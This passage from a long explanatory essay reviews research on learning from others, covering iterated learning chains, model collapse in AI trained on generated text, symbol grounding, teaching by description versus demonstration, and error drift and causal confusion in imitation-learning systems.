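If she hears the opposite, her belief falls to 0.03. A learner whose teacher believes the truth therefore adopts it with probability 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.03, or about 0.63. If her teacher is mistaken, the probability is about 0.09. With each successive learner, the chance of believing the truth falls from 1 to 0.63, then 0.43, then 0.32, and continues towards 0.2. This happens even though nobody lies or reasons badly, because each learner applies the same prior again but receives the evidence that first overcame it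 only through one unreliable report.

More accurate reports slow the drift but don't stop it. The gap between the chain and the prior halves in a little over one generation at 90 per cent accuracy and in about eleven generations at 99 per cent, but the chain ends at 0.2 in both cases.

The proof assumes that learners choose a hypothesis at random according to their beliefs, and people may not do this. If each learner instead adopts whichever hypothesis seems more likely, she believes her teacher's report, and the chain settles at 0.5. But if the prior for the true hypothesis is only 0.05, that hypothesis remains less likely than the alternative even after a favourable report, and it disappears after one generation. The outcome therefore depends on how learners choose, but under either rule it doesn't depend on which hypothesis is true.

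Human chains can behave similarly. In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky (2007) had people learn how the length of one bar depended on the length of another. Each person's answers became the next person's examples. The chains began with different relationships, including a random one, but most ended with the two bars growing longer together, which is apparently what people tend to expect.

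Drifting towards what learners expect can be an improvement. Bunyan, Bullock and Houghton (2024), in *An iterated learning model of language change*, simulated a tutor who teaches part of a language to a pupil, who then becomes the next tutor. Pupils have to work out how to express meanings they were never taught. Over the generations, the languages can become stable and regular, with parts of a message standing for parts of its meaning. Becoming easier to learn makes a language better because it has no outside fact to match, but a report about a mushroom can become easier to believe while becoming less accurate.

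### When each generation also looks at the world

In *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet* (2009), Aaron Beppu and Griffiths changed one assumption by giving learners in their chains evidence from the world as well as from the previous learner. How much this helps depends on what each learner passes on.

In the two-hypothesis example, suppose each learner also makes one observation of her own, which is right 90 per cent of the time. If she gives it the same weight as her teacher's report, the chance that she holds the truth settles at about 0.57. This is much better than 0.2, but if she ignored her teacher and relied on her one observation, the chance would be 0.63. Learners in the chain do slightly worse because they treat a secondhand report as if it were another direct observation.

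Suppose each learner passes on how strongly she believes each hypothesis, instead of one report. The first learner starts with odds of 1 to 4 in favour of the truth. Each correct observation multiplies the odds by 9, and each incorrect one divides them by 9. If nine of ten learners observe correctly, the final odds are 9⁸ / 4 to 1, or about ten million to one. The last learner then believes what one person would after making all ten observations. Beppu and Griffiths concluded that knowledge can build up over generations in this way, but not when learners pass on only examples of their behaviour.

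People usually need language to convey how strongly they believe something and on what evidence. This is one reason to expect more from written advice, such as game players leave for the next generation, than from bare records of what people did. People also need to be honest about what they observed and what they only heard from others. Otherwise later learners will count the same evidence twice, like a forager who trusts two acquaintances who both relied on the same guidebook.

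### A wheel that improved without an explanation

The Bayesian learners pass on beliefs about how the world works, but a population might improve its technology without them. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in *Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology* (2019). Students tried to make a wheel roll down a sloping track as fast as possible by moving weights along its four spokes. Each student had five attempts, then passed their last two arrangements and the resulting speeds to the next person in a chain of five.

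The wheels got faster over the generations. To test whether understanding also improved, the researchers showed participants pairs of wheels and asked which would roll faster. Later participants did no better than earlier ones. Two things affect a wheel's speed: weights near the centre make it easier to set turning, and an off-centre balance can give it a push at the start. People rarely worked out both effects.

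In a second condition, participants could also write down a theory for the next person, but this didn't produce faster wheels. The theories usually covered only one of the two factors, and participants who received a theory tended to explore that factor and neglect the other. A partly correct lesson narrowed their search, as it had for the preschool children who were shown one function of a toy.

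Critics doubted that understanding mattered so little. François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment in *Technical Reasoning Is Important for Cumulative Technological Culture* (2021) and found that people's understanding improved along with the wheels. The two experiments disagree about whether understanding usually grows with a technology. The original is still an example of a technology improving without better understanding, if its test was sensitive enough to detect what people had learned. It might not have been, because a student can have a feel for good arrangements that doesn't help her compare two unfamiliar wheels.

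Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that understanding is often partial. For *The Role of Causal Knowledge in the Evolution of Traditional Technology* (2021), Jacob Harris and colleagues interviewed Hadza hunters in Tanzania about their bows. The men understood some of the mechanics, but not all the features that make the bows work well.

*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* concludes from such research that people need only copy successful solutions selectively. But someone has to find out which solutions succeed. Derex's students did not have to understand their wheels, but they rolled each one down the track and saw its speed, so a chain of five generations included 25 direct tests. If they had passed on drawings of wheels without rolling them, they would have had no way to tell a better wheel from a worse one.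 Even with testing, improvement is slower when results are noisy or delayed, according to *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*.

### Models trained on the output of models

Engineers met the same problem when AI-written text began to fill the web, where they collect training data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme case in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on text the first had written, and so on. The models got worse with each generation, which the researchers called model collapse, and the later ones produced repetitive nonsense. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original data in each generation's training set.

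Rare things disappear first. Suppose one document in a hundred mentions a certain disease, and each model learns from 100 documents written by the one before. Even if the first model has learned this frequency perfectly, there is a 0.99^100, or 37 per cent, chance that none of its 100 documents mentions the disease. The disease will then be missing from the next model's training data and from that of every later model. Students who sampled gambles missed the rare prize for the same reason, though they could have pressed the button again. With 1,000 documents, the chance of losing the disease in one generation is only about 1 in 23,000, but errors in its estimated frequency still build up over the generations.

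Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected that nobody deletes all human writing whenever a new model appears. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), they compared replacing the old data with adding new data to it. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the expected error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten generations it is ten times what it was after one. If the old data stay and each generation adds an equal amount, the error after n generations is at most:

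1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the original. This sum never exceeds 1.65, however many generations there are. By generation n, the newest batch is only one part in n of the data, so its errors shift the result by only 1/n as much, and their contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/n². Experiments with language models and image generators also showed that accumulating data prevented collapse.

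In 2025, *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, by Schaeffer and colleagues, found that researchers were using eight different definitions of collapse, and argued that the most alarming predictions relied on unrealistic assumptions such as throwing away the real data. But *Strong Model Collapse*, published the same year by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, found that in the settings they analysed, even a small fixed share of synthetic data could eventually stop a model from improving as its training set grew, even if the model did not get steadily worse.

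Checking changes the outcome for models, as it does for snerdwumps. Bingji Yi and colleagues, in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), studied models trained on synthetic data that a person or a better model had screened. Screening could make each generation better than the last for a while, but the models eventually drifted towards the checker's beliefs, so a biased checker halted or reversed the gains. This resembles Griffiths and Kalish's result, with the checker's beliefs in place of the learners' prior. Checks against the world, such as running a program to see if it works, are less prone to this problem.

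Keeping old human text solves only part of Rogers's problem, because it can't tell a model what has changed since people wrote it.

### People who learn from AI

People now also learn from AI systems that learned from people. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI system to a version of Rogers's model. Each of 1,000 simulated people can learn alone, copy another person, or consult the AI without penalty. After every round, the AI's knowledge becomes the average of everyone's. In this version, the penalty for learning alone is a lower chance of success, about 63 per cent, so it directly affects how much people know.

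The AI made no difference to the population's average understanding in the long run. As in Rogers's model, people switched to the easier source until it was no better than learning alone. Making learning from the AI easier or more reliable compared with learning from people did not help either.

Collins and colleagues then tried two kinds of caution. In the first, people couldn't use the AI when it was less reliable on average than learning alone. They relied on it much less, but the population's understanding stayed the same. In the second, people looked at the AI's answer and learned alone if it seemed wrong. Their understanding improved, though less so when the world changed very quickly. This second approach amounts to critical social learning, because people judge each answer rather than the source as a whole. It likewise requires that people can recognise a bad answer without too much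 effort.

The AI could also learn directly from the world. When it did this successfully and with little effort, everyone's understanding rose substantially, whether or not people checked its answers. When it did this with little effort but badly, it spread its mistakes, and the population ended up worse informed unless people checked. An AI can thus do some of the work of Rogers's lone learners, but only if it explores reliably.

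Unlike Rogers's model, the simulation also assumed that learning from the AI made people worse at learning alone. Each consultation reduced a person's chance of success when learning alone by a tenth, so after seven it would be less than half what it had been. Understanding then fell below the level that critical copiers reached without this loss of skill, because people were worse at correcting the AI when it was wrong. If they could also learn from one another, which the simulation assumed did not reduce their skill, they gradually stopped using the AI and their understanding recovered. The size of the loss was assumed rather than measured, and real users may not notice a decline in their own skills or change their habits in response.

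Whether copying weakens a learner may depend on what it learns while copying. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated learners searching a walled grid for rewards. The learners could watch an expert for ten rounds, then searched alone for another ten. One kind of learner chose its moves partly by heading towards the expert. Without a world model, a map of which moves led where, its performance collapsed once the expert had gone, and it did worse than a similar learner that had never had an expert. When the same kind of learner also built such a map, it could work out new routes after the expert left, and it kept improving and eventually beat all the others.

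## How a description can stand in for many encounters (1990–2026)

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

A warning about red mushrooms with white spots can spare a forager many dangerous encounters, but only if she knows what "red" and "spots" mean. Someone could explain those words, but she would have to know the words in the explanation. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a learner could get started. He imagined somebody trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each time the learner looks up a string of unfamiliar characters, she finds more unfamiliar characters, and she never learns what any of them means.

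Harnad thought an adult might just be able to learn Chinese from text alone, since people have deciphered ancient scripts with the help of a first language and some idea of what the writers were likely to write about. He thought someone with no first language could never do it, even with the whole of Chinese literature to read. That learner would have only text, whereas Locke's blind man lacked one sense and could understand most of what he read.

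Harnad was criticizing symbolic AI, in which a program follows explicit rules for rearranging symbols according to their shapes. He drew on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, who imagined answering Chinese messages by following such rules without understanding any Chinese. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle's argument was also meant to count against neural networks, while Harnad's was not. Harnad wanted a neural network to connect words to things. He also thought a machine did not need grounding if it could do its job without it, though he suspected that robots would work better with it.

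His solution starts with words that a learner grounds in direct experience. To use the word "horse", she has to find the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys, which takes more than judging whether two animals look alike. She finds them by guessing and learning from her mistakes. Once she has learned "stripes" in the same way, someone can tell her that a zebra is a horse with stripes. She can then recognise the first zebra she meets, because the new word inherits its grounding from the two old ones.

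Harnad claimed only that some words have to come from direct experience, and "horse" need not be one of them. He also thought people can get a word wrong when they learn it from direct experience. Someone who knows gold as a shiny yellow metal may mistake fool's gold for it, and then have to look for features that distinguish the two. Descriptions have limits too. "A horse with stripes" would help a traveller pick out a zebra among giraffes and antelopes, but it wouldn't warn her that zebras are much harder to ride than horses.

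### How few words a dictionary reader needs

If a few words can give meaning to all the others, how many does a learner need? *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats this as a problem about networks, with an arrow from each word in a definition to the word it defines. A dictionary of six words is enough to show the method, if we ignore small grammatical words such as "not" and "like":

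- hot: not cold
- cold: not hot
- hard: not soft
- soft: not hard
- ice: cold and hard
- icy: like ice

No other definition uses "icy", so a reader can leave it until last. None of the remaining definitions uses "ice", so she can put that off too. The other four words make up what researchers call the dictionary's kernel. They form two circles, because "hot" and "cold" define each other, and so do "hard" and "soft". The reader needs to know only one word from each circle in advance, so any of four pairs is enough. If she knows "cold" and "soft", for example, she can work out "hot" and "hard", then "ice", then "icy".

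Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, analysed four real English dictionaries in this way. Nobody knows a quick method for finding the smallest set of words that breaks every circle in a large network. After several days of computing, the researchers found sets for the two larger dictionaries that were close to the minimum size but may have been slightly larger.

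| Dictionary | Words analysed | Words in the kernel | Smallest sufficient set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

In every case, the smallest set was no more than about 1.5 per cent of the dictionary. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are for people with limited English, and their editors meant to define everything with 2,000 familiar words. They didn't fully keep to this limit, but in principle a much smaller vocabulary would have been enough. Kernel words also tend to be somewhat more common than other words, and children tend to learn them somewhat earlier.

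Each dictionary has a vast number of different smallest sets of words from which all its other words can be defined. A learner who can't ground the words in one set may therefore be able to start from another, which might help explain how blind people can build so much on touch and hearing.

These figures count words rather than experiences, and they probably make grounding look easier than it is. In the six-word dictionary, someone who has felt cold but never heat will learn that "hot" means "not cold", which also describes a lukewarm bath. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues accept that people have to see or smell some things for themselves, such as the colour ochre, and they leave words for new sensations out of their argument. But their method cannot identify those words. If a dictionary defines scarlet as a bright red, the method treats "scarlet" as learnable by anyone who knows "bright"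 and "red", even a blind person who knows "red" only from conversation.

The method also ignores word order and uses only the first meaning of each word. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions of Abstract Meaning* (2025) explains that this assumes a word always has its first meaning when it appears in another word's definition. The number of words a reader needs could be quite different from the exact figures reported, but the general finding that a small vocabulary can define a large one is easier to believe.

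### Foragers that learned from calls

Even if learners can acquire most words by description, they may not do better than learners who find things out directly. Angelo Cangelosi and Harnad compared the two ways of learning in a simulation (*The adaptive advantage of symbolic theft over sensorimotor toil*, 2001). They called learning by trial and error "toil" and learning from others' words "theft".

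Simulated foragers moved around a grid that held 40 mushrooms of four kinds. They had to learn to eat mushrooms with black spots and to mark the location of those with dark stalks. If a mushroom had both features, they had to eat it, mark it and come back later, because more would grow there. Three other features varied but made no difference.

Each forager had a small neural network, which the program corrected after every action. The best 20 of the 100 foragers in each generation had five offspring each, which did not inherit what their parents had learned. For the first 200 generations, every forager learned to eat and mark by toil. After that, they also had to learn which mushrooms to return to. Toilers learned this from the mushrooms' features, as before, while thieves received no information about the features and relied on another forager's calls.

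The most successful thieves correctly returned to an average of 54.7 mushrooms, compared with 44.1 for the most successful toilers. When Cangelosi and Harnad started a population with equal numbers of each, the thieves took over completely in fewer than ten generations. Unlike the copiers in Rogers's model, they kept their advantage as they spread, because the mushrooms never changed and every thief had first learned the basic categories for itself.

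The result is weaker evidence for learning by description than it first appears. Nobody gave the thieves the rule "return to any mushroom you would both eat and mark." They heard calls, and the program corrected their mistakes just as it corrected the toilers'. They probably did better because the calls left out the three irrelevant features, which made the pattern easier to find. That is an advantage of words, but the thieves still learned by trial and error. They also heard a call at each mushroom, so their scores don't show whether they could have recognised the right ones by sight.

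The benefits of theft also depended on food being plentiful. Cangelosi and Harnad mention unpublished simulations by two students in which food was scarce and a forager that called out risked losing its mushroom to a thief. Toilers then did better than thieves, and the foragers stayed silent. Real foragers who keep their best spots secret do so for much the same reason.

### Students who saw no examples

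Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, came much closer to testing whether a description can replace experience. They paired 224 people recruited online. In each round, one partner, the teacher, clicked on 50 pictures of creatures to find out which belonged to an invented species. The rule for membership could be as simple as having no wings or could combine several features. The teacher then explained the species to the other partner, the student, in an online chat. Both then picked out members of the species from 50 new pictures, without being able to reread the chat.

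The students had seen no examples, but on average their accuracy was only 5.3 percentage points below their teachers'. Learning from conversation was also faster. On average, pairs spent 57 seconds less writing to each other about a species than the teacher had spent studying its pictures. Some of that difference may come from the experiment's design, since teachers had to click on all 50 pictures even if they worked out the rule after ten.

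Most of the messages about a species contained general statements, such as "they have saber teeth", and few teachers described the pictures one by one. From a general statement, the student learns which features matter, which the teacher had to work out by comparing pictures. The statement also applies to creatures that neither of them has seen, as the warning about red mushrooms does. Students could also ask questions, and nearly two-thirds of the messages about the species came in the discussion after the teacher's first explanation. The results may therefore not apply to a written description, when the student has no one to ask.

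The students also picked up their teachers' mistakes. On average, they disagreed with their own teacher about 11.1 of the 50 test pictures, compared with about 13.5 when the researchers paired them at random with teachers who had taught the same species. Students had no examples to check their teacher's description against, so if the teacher had misunderstood the species, the student usually misunderstood it in a similar way.

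Because the students had only reports, this experiment does test whether words can replace direct experience. For a rule about visible features, a short conversation replaced 50 examples almost completely. But the students already knew what wings, teeth and orange looked like, so they had the grounding that Harnad's dictionary reader lacks. Students could struggle when teachers couldn't find the obvious word. One teacher described wingless bugs as "like a worm", and another explained thorns as "sharp edge branches".

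### When it is better to show than to tell

Chopra and colleagues compared conversation with learning from examples alone, but a teacher can also show well-chosen examples. Theodore Sumers and colleagues compared teaching by chat and by demonstration in 2020, then ran two larger experiments for a 2023 paper also called *Show or Tell?*.

In one experiment with 416 people, learners moved around a screen collecting shapes that were each worth plus or minus one point. Only the teacher could see the values. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent the learner a message or replayed the round while the learner watched. The simplest rules for the values depended on one feature, such as colour. Others depended on combinations, so that filled pink shapes and hollow blue ones might be good while hollow pink and filled blue ones were bad. At the end, learners had to give the value of each of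 the eight possible shapes.

Language worked better, and its advantage grew as the rules became more complex. The researchers' statistical model implies that a learner's odds of giving a correct value were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstration for the simplest rules, 2.3 times for the intermediate ones and 3.6 times for the hardest. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on rules that were too simple, although the evidence that the groups differed in this was weak. For example, a learner who sees a teacher collect mostly triangles may decide that triangles are always good and miss that colour also matters.

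In the other experiment, with 568 people, this advantage disappeared when teachers could see which objects were good but not their colour, shape or fill. Those who taught by chat could no longer state the rule, so they referred to particular objects by position ("top left the top 2 are negative"). Their learners did much worse and, even with the simplest rules, scored fewer points than learners who watched demonstrations. Demonstrators who couldn't see the features taught about as well as before, because they only had to collect the good objects and their learners could see what those objects had in common.

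A description can replace many examples only if the speaker has identified the features that matter and has words for them. An expert forager who picks the right mushrooms without knowing how she recognises them may teach novices better by taking them into the woods than by writing a guidebook.

Demonstrations might also have worked better if teachers had taught more deliberately. In about three-quarters of the demonstrations in the second experiment, the teacher just scored as many points as possible. People in *Showing versus Doing* took detours to show which tiles were safe, but teachers in this game had only eight seconds and lost points if they picked up a bad object to show that it was bad.

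### A model that reads advice and plays

In these experiments, learners had either a description or examples, but people usually have some of each and have to combine them. Colas and colleagues built a computer model that does this in simple video games and presented it at a major machine-learning conference in 2026. The games look like coloured squares on a grid, and a new player doesn't know which squares are deadly, which she can push or how to win.

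The model treats every possible set of rules as a small program that it can run, and these programs are its candidate world models. A game with just five kinds of object has more than 10²⁰ possible rule sets, far too many to check. The model therefore keeps 20 candidates at a time, changes one rule in a candidate and tends to keep the change if the new version explains the evidence better. It compares candidates using the rule introduced with the mushroom forager:

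P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

The prior, P(T), is higher for games with fewer rules. To estimate P(E | T), the probability of the player's experience given a candidate program, the model replays her moves in each candidate 20 times and counts how often the same things happen. If her square disappeared when it touched a yellow one, candidates in which yellow squares kill the player will get a higher estimate.

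Estimating P(L | T), the probability of the advice, is harder because people can word the same advice in many ways. Colas and colleagues used a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. They gave it the rules of a candidate game and asked it to write advice for a new player. Multiplying the probabilities it assigned to each word of the message the player received gives the probability that it would write exactly that message.

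Suppose the message is "avoid yellow at all cost!" After "avoid", the language model might give "yellow" a probability of 0.4 if the rules say that yellow squares kill, but only 0.002 if they don't. If the other words are equally likely either way, the whole message is 200 times as likely when yellow kills. The exact probability of the message is tiny in both cases, but only the ratio matters. A player who initially gave yellow a 10 per cent chance of being deadly should now raise it to:

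(0.1 × 200) / (0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.96

Now suppose she brushes against a yellow square and survives. Say there is a one-in-20 chance that this would happen even if yellow kills, perhaps because she misjudged whether the squares touched. Her belief should fall to:

(0.1 × 200 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 200 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.53

After a second harmless touch, it falls to 0.05. Two touches are therefore enough to discredit the warning, but a player who believes the warning has no reason to touch a yellow square.

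The computer model has the same weakness. Its choice of what to try depends partly on how much its 20 candidates disagree about the result, so the more convincing the advice, the less value the model assigns to checking it. If 12 candidates predict that touching yellow is fatal and 8 predict that nothing will happen, the value of checking is 1 − 12/20, or 0.4. If a warning leads all 20 to predict death, the value is 1 − 20/20, or zero.

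### What the advice changed

Colas and colleagues tested the model alongside 120 people, split into three groups of 40. One group learned only by playing, one also read advice from an earlier human player, and one also read advice that the model had written after playing. Each person played five of the ten games, so about 20 people per group played any one game. Everyone had 15 lives to get through four levels of each game. The model played each game 20 times under each condition.

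Advice from human players cut the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model. The model's advice also helped people, and seemed to help them slightly more than human advice did, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The model learned more from model-written advice than from human advice, partly because people often wrote things it could not use, such as "orange is like terminator".

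Some of the benefit came from avoiding danger. In four games, players who received warnings died 37 to 67 per cent less often. Advice also sped up discovery. In *relational*, a game in which players must push objects together to make new ones, those who had read about this found the essential combinations 43 to 83 per cent faster.

Advice helped least in *aliens*, *missileCommand* and *plaqueAttack*, which mainly require quick reactions and accurate movements. Ryle would have expected this, since a player can know that she should dodge the red squares and still be too slow to do it. But ten games are too few to tell whether the need for motor skill or some other difference between them explains the result. For instance, the model mastered *aliens* within two lives without advice, so there may have been less to learn in that game.

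About 11 per cent of the human messages contained errors. One player of *relational* advised others to push blue squares into orange ones instead of yellow ones. In *avoidGeorge*, one human player and the model received a false warning that green blocks were dangerous. Neither touched a green block in the first three attempts, while other players touched them five times on average. The instructions had said that messages might contain mistakes, but this player still didn't test the warning. A single case proves little, but this one fits what the calculation about yellow squares predicts, and it resembles how a demonstration stopped preschool children from exploring a toy.

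Everyone who received advice also played the game, with the message still on the screen, so these results show advice adding to experience rather than replacing it. A version of the model that was given the exact rules solved most games within its first life and had almost nothing left to learn by playing, which suggests how far a perfect description could go. But it received the rules as a program in which it could rehearse its moves, and it could carry out its plans without fumbling the controls. The players' messages were less complete than that program, and a human reader could not have used even a complete message as well as the model did.

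A description is also of little use to a learner that can't turn it into good plans. When the researchers had a language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, play the games directly, without candidate programs, it usually passed the first level in only three of the ten games, even with human advice. The model dates from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence of what current systems could do with the same advice.

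### Ten players with two lives each

The advice in the main experiment came from people who had finished playing and often knew the game well. Real advisers may have seen only a little of what they describe. Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, had studied this in people, using the same kind of game. Each person had only two lives, then wrote a message for the next player. These messages helped later players get further than earlier ones, and chains of players improved in much the same way as individuals who played alone with unlimited lives.

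Colas and colleagues repeated this with their model, using chains of ten players with two lives each. Performance improved over the generations in eight of the ten games. In the other two, *aliens* and *preconditions*, the first generation had already mastered the game. Some chains had almost nothing left to learn by the second generation, while others improved more slowly.

Every player in these chains tested the advice against the game, so the chains didn't simply drift towards the players' prior beliefs, as those of Griffiths and Kalish did. Each player also passed on a description of the rules, not just a few examples of the game's behaviour. But it based this description on the candidate rules it thought most likely, without recording how sure it was. A rule it had tested twenty times could therefore look the same to the next player as one it had guessed.

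Progress was less reliable in *relational* and *plaqueAttack*, where later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones. In *relational*, one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish, so a player who knows all the rules can still waste both lives. In *plaqueAttack*, players can survive either by shooting the attackers or by winning back damaged bases. A message usually described only one of these strategies, which discouraged later players from trying the other. Colas and colleagues suggest letting each player learn from several teachers or choose among them. That would help in *plaqueAttack* if the teachers had found different strategies, but not if they had all learned from the same message.

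## Machines that copy recorded behaviour (2011–2026)

Players who received bad advice about a video game could find out by playing, but a system that learns only by imitation can't test what it is taught, because it doesn't act during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* why engineers still favour imitation for robots and self-driving cars. Showing a machine how to grasp an object is often easier than writing a formula that rewards good grasping, and the machine doesn't have to explore.

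### How a copier drifts

Suppose a system learns to steer from recordings of a good driver, who always stays near the middle of the lane. When the system drives, it makes a small error and drifts towards the kerb. The recordings contain almost no examples of driving near the kerb, so it is more likely to make another error there, which takes it even further from the situations in the recordings.

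Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how fast such errors can grow, and presented the work at a conference in 2011. Let T be the number of steps in a task, each of which costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the copier chooses a different action from the expert in the situations that the expert gets into. Then:

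copier's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + εT²

The copier has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε. After that mistake, it may do everything wrong for as many as T steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, it can make as many as 0.001 × 100² = 10 extra mistakes on average.

A simple case comes fairly close to this limit. Suppose the first mistake ruins every step from then on. On 100-step trips, the copier completes about 90 per cent perfectly and loses about half the steps in each of the others, for an average loss of about 5 steps per trip. On trips ten times as long, the average loss is about 368 steps, roughly 75 times as many.

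### When the expert corrects the learner

Ross and his colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The system first learns from the expert's recordings, then drives by itself. The expert reviews the situations it got into and records what he or she would have done in each. The engineers add these answers to the recordings, retrain the system and repeat the process. This gives the system examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

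With this method, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If u is 1, the limit in the example is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, instead of 10. But if a single wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as 100, and the limit is 10 again. Also, ε is now the system's error rate in the situations it gets into itself, which may be harder to keep low than its error rate when copying an expert who stays in the middle of the lane.

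Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game, on a track floating in space that a kart could fall off at any point. The system learned to steer by copying a person's driving. Recording more of that driving did not help, because the laps were all very similar and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the system almost never fell off after five rounds of corrections, and never did after fifteen.

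The same problem appeared in *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The copier often got stuck against obstacles because no recording showed how to get out of that position. It eventually learned to free itself after it received corrections for these situations.

DAgger combines direct experience with social transmission. The learner has to act and make mistakes, but it doesn't have to work out the right response from the consequences, because the expert supplies it. The method takes a lot of the expert's time, and it can be dangerous if the system is learning to drive a real car.

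### When recordings are enough

Foster and colleagues argue that copying without corrections need not be so much worse. They studied systems trained with logarithmic loss, a common penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the expert's choice. The penalty is 0.11 if that probability was 90 per cent and 4.6 if it was 1 per cent. The sum of these penalties over a trip depends on the probability that the system would have reproduced the entire trip, so training with this penalty directly improves its chance of doing so.

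Suppose a system must pick the right policy, or way of choosing actions, from about 22,000 candidates, using 10,000 recorded trips. The measure of difficulty is the natural logarithm of the number of candidates, here 10, divided by the number of trips, which gives 0.001. The older analysis treats this as the error rate for a single step and multiplies it by T², so with T = 100 the limit is 10. Foster and colleagues show that, up to a constant, the same figure also limits the chance of departing from the expert's actions anywhere in a trip, so it needs multiplying only by T, which gives 0.1. If the total reward for a trip has a fixed maximum however long the trip is, the limit does not depend on the trip's length.

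This result depends on three conditions. One of the candidate policies must match the expert's exactly, the system must use the same policy throughout the trip rather than learn a separate one for each step, and the expert must always respond to the same situation in the same way. If the expert's choices vary and every step earns a reward, the cost can again grow with T², unless mistakes are easy to recover from. When the conditions hold, then without further assumptions, even an expert's corrections can't improve on the guarantee for copying. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, copying did not get worse as the tasks got longer.

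The two results are compatible, because the racing and Mario experiments probably didn't meet these conditions. The kart's steering was a weighted sum of the colours in a 25-by-19-pixel image, which could hardly match a person's steering exactly. The Mario expert had access to the game's internal state, while the copier received only features of the screen. Foster and colleagues accept that copying is probably unstable in practice and that corrections probably help, for reasons that existing theory doesn't capture well.

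### Braking because the brake light is on

A machine that copies behaviour can also learn the wrong reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical system that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the system learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. A second system, which can't see the dashboard, learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

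This mistake is hard to detect from recordings. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes five times, for 30 frames each time. A system that brakes whenever the brake light was on in the previous frame will be wrong only at the start and end of each braking. That is 10 frames, so it predicts the driver's behaviour with 99 per cent accuracy. On the road, though, it will never brake, because the light is off when it sets out and only braking can turn it on.

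de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in several simulated tasks by adding the previous action to what the system could see. In three Atari games, they drew it as a number on the screen. Systems with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to play as well as those without it, or never managed to. In *Pong*, they predicted the expert's moves better but scored fewer points.

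They also cite another group's experiment in a realistic driving game. A system given its car's recent positions predicted the recorded driving better than one without them, with an error measure of 0.83 compared with 0.99. But it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other system. The collision figures varied a lot, so the exact difference is uncertain, but the system with the better prediction score did not drive better.

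De Haan and colleagues propose a fix that uses interventions. They train a network that can ignore any combination of the features it sees. With ten features, this gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different theories of what the expert responds to. They then look for situations in which the theories predict different actions, and ask the expert what to do. If the brake light is on and the road is clear, an expert who says "keep driving" rules out every theory in which the light alone causes braking. In their tests, this method needed far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger. When no expert is available, the system can try different theories and see which earns the most reward.

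Engineers can sometimes remove a false cue without any new interaction, if they already know what it is. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with systems that see a few moments of history and learn to repeat their last action. Its method uses only recordings, but it works because the researchers knew that the previous action was the misleading cue, which is causal knowledge the recordings lacked.

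The problem was still common in November 2026. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it "a standing hazard of imitation learning". Its examples include driving systems that see their own speed and learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and robots that associate actions with a camera angle and ignore their instructions. Asking an expert for corrections is a general remedy, but a laborious one. Otherwise, each case has needed its own remedy. Some researchers attribute these failures to drift rather than to confusion about causes. In either case, more of the same recordings may not help. If a system can predict its training data perfectly by copying something in its input, training it on more such data will not correct the copying.

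### What records leave open

Causal confusion in machines that copy behaviour is one example of a general limit on learning from observation. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) builds on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing means observing how often two things occur together. Doing means intervening, as when a doctor gives a drug to find out its effect. Imagining means asking what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a patient who died would have lived with a different treatment.

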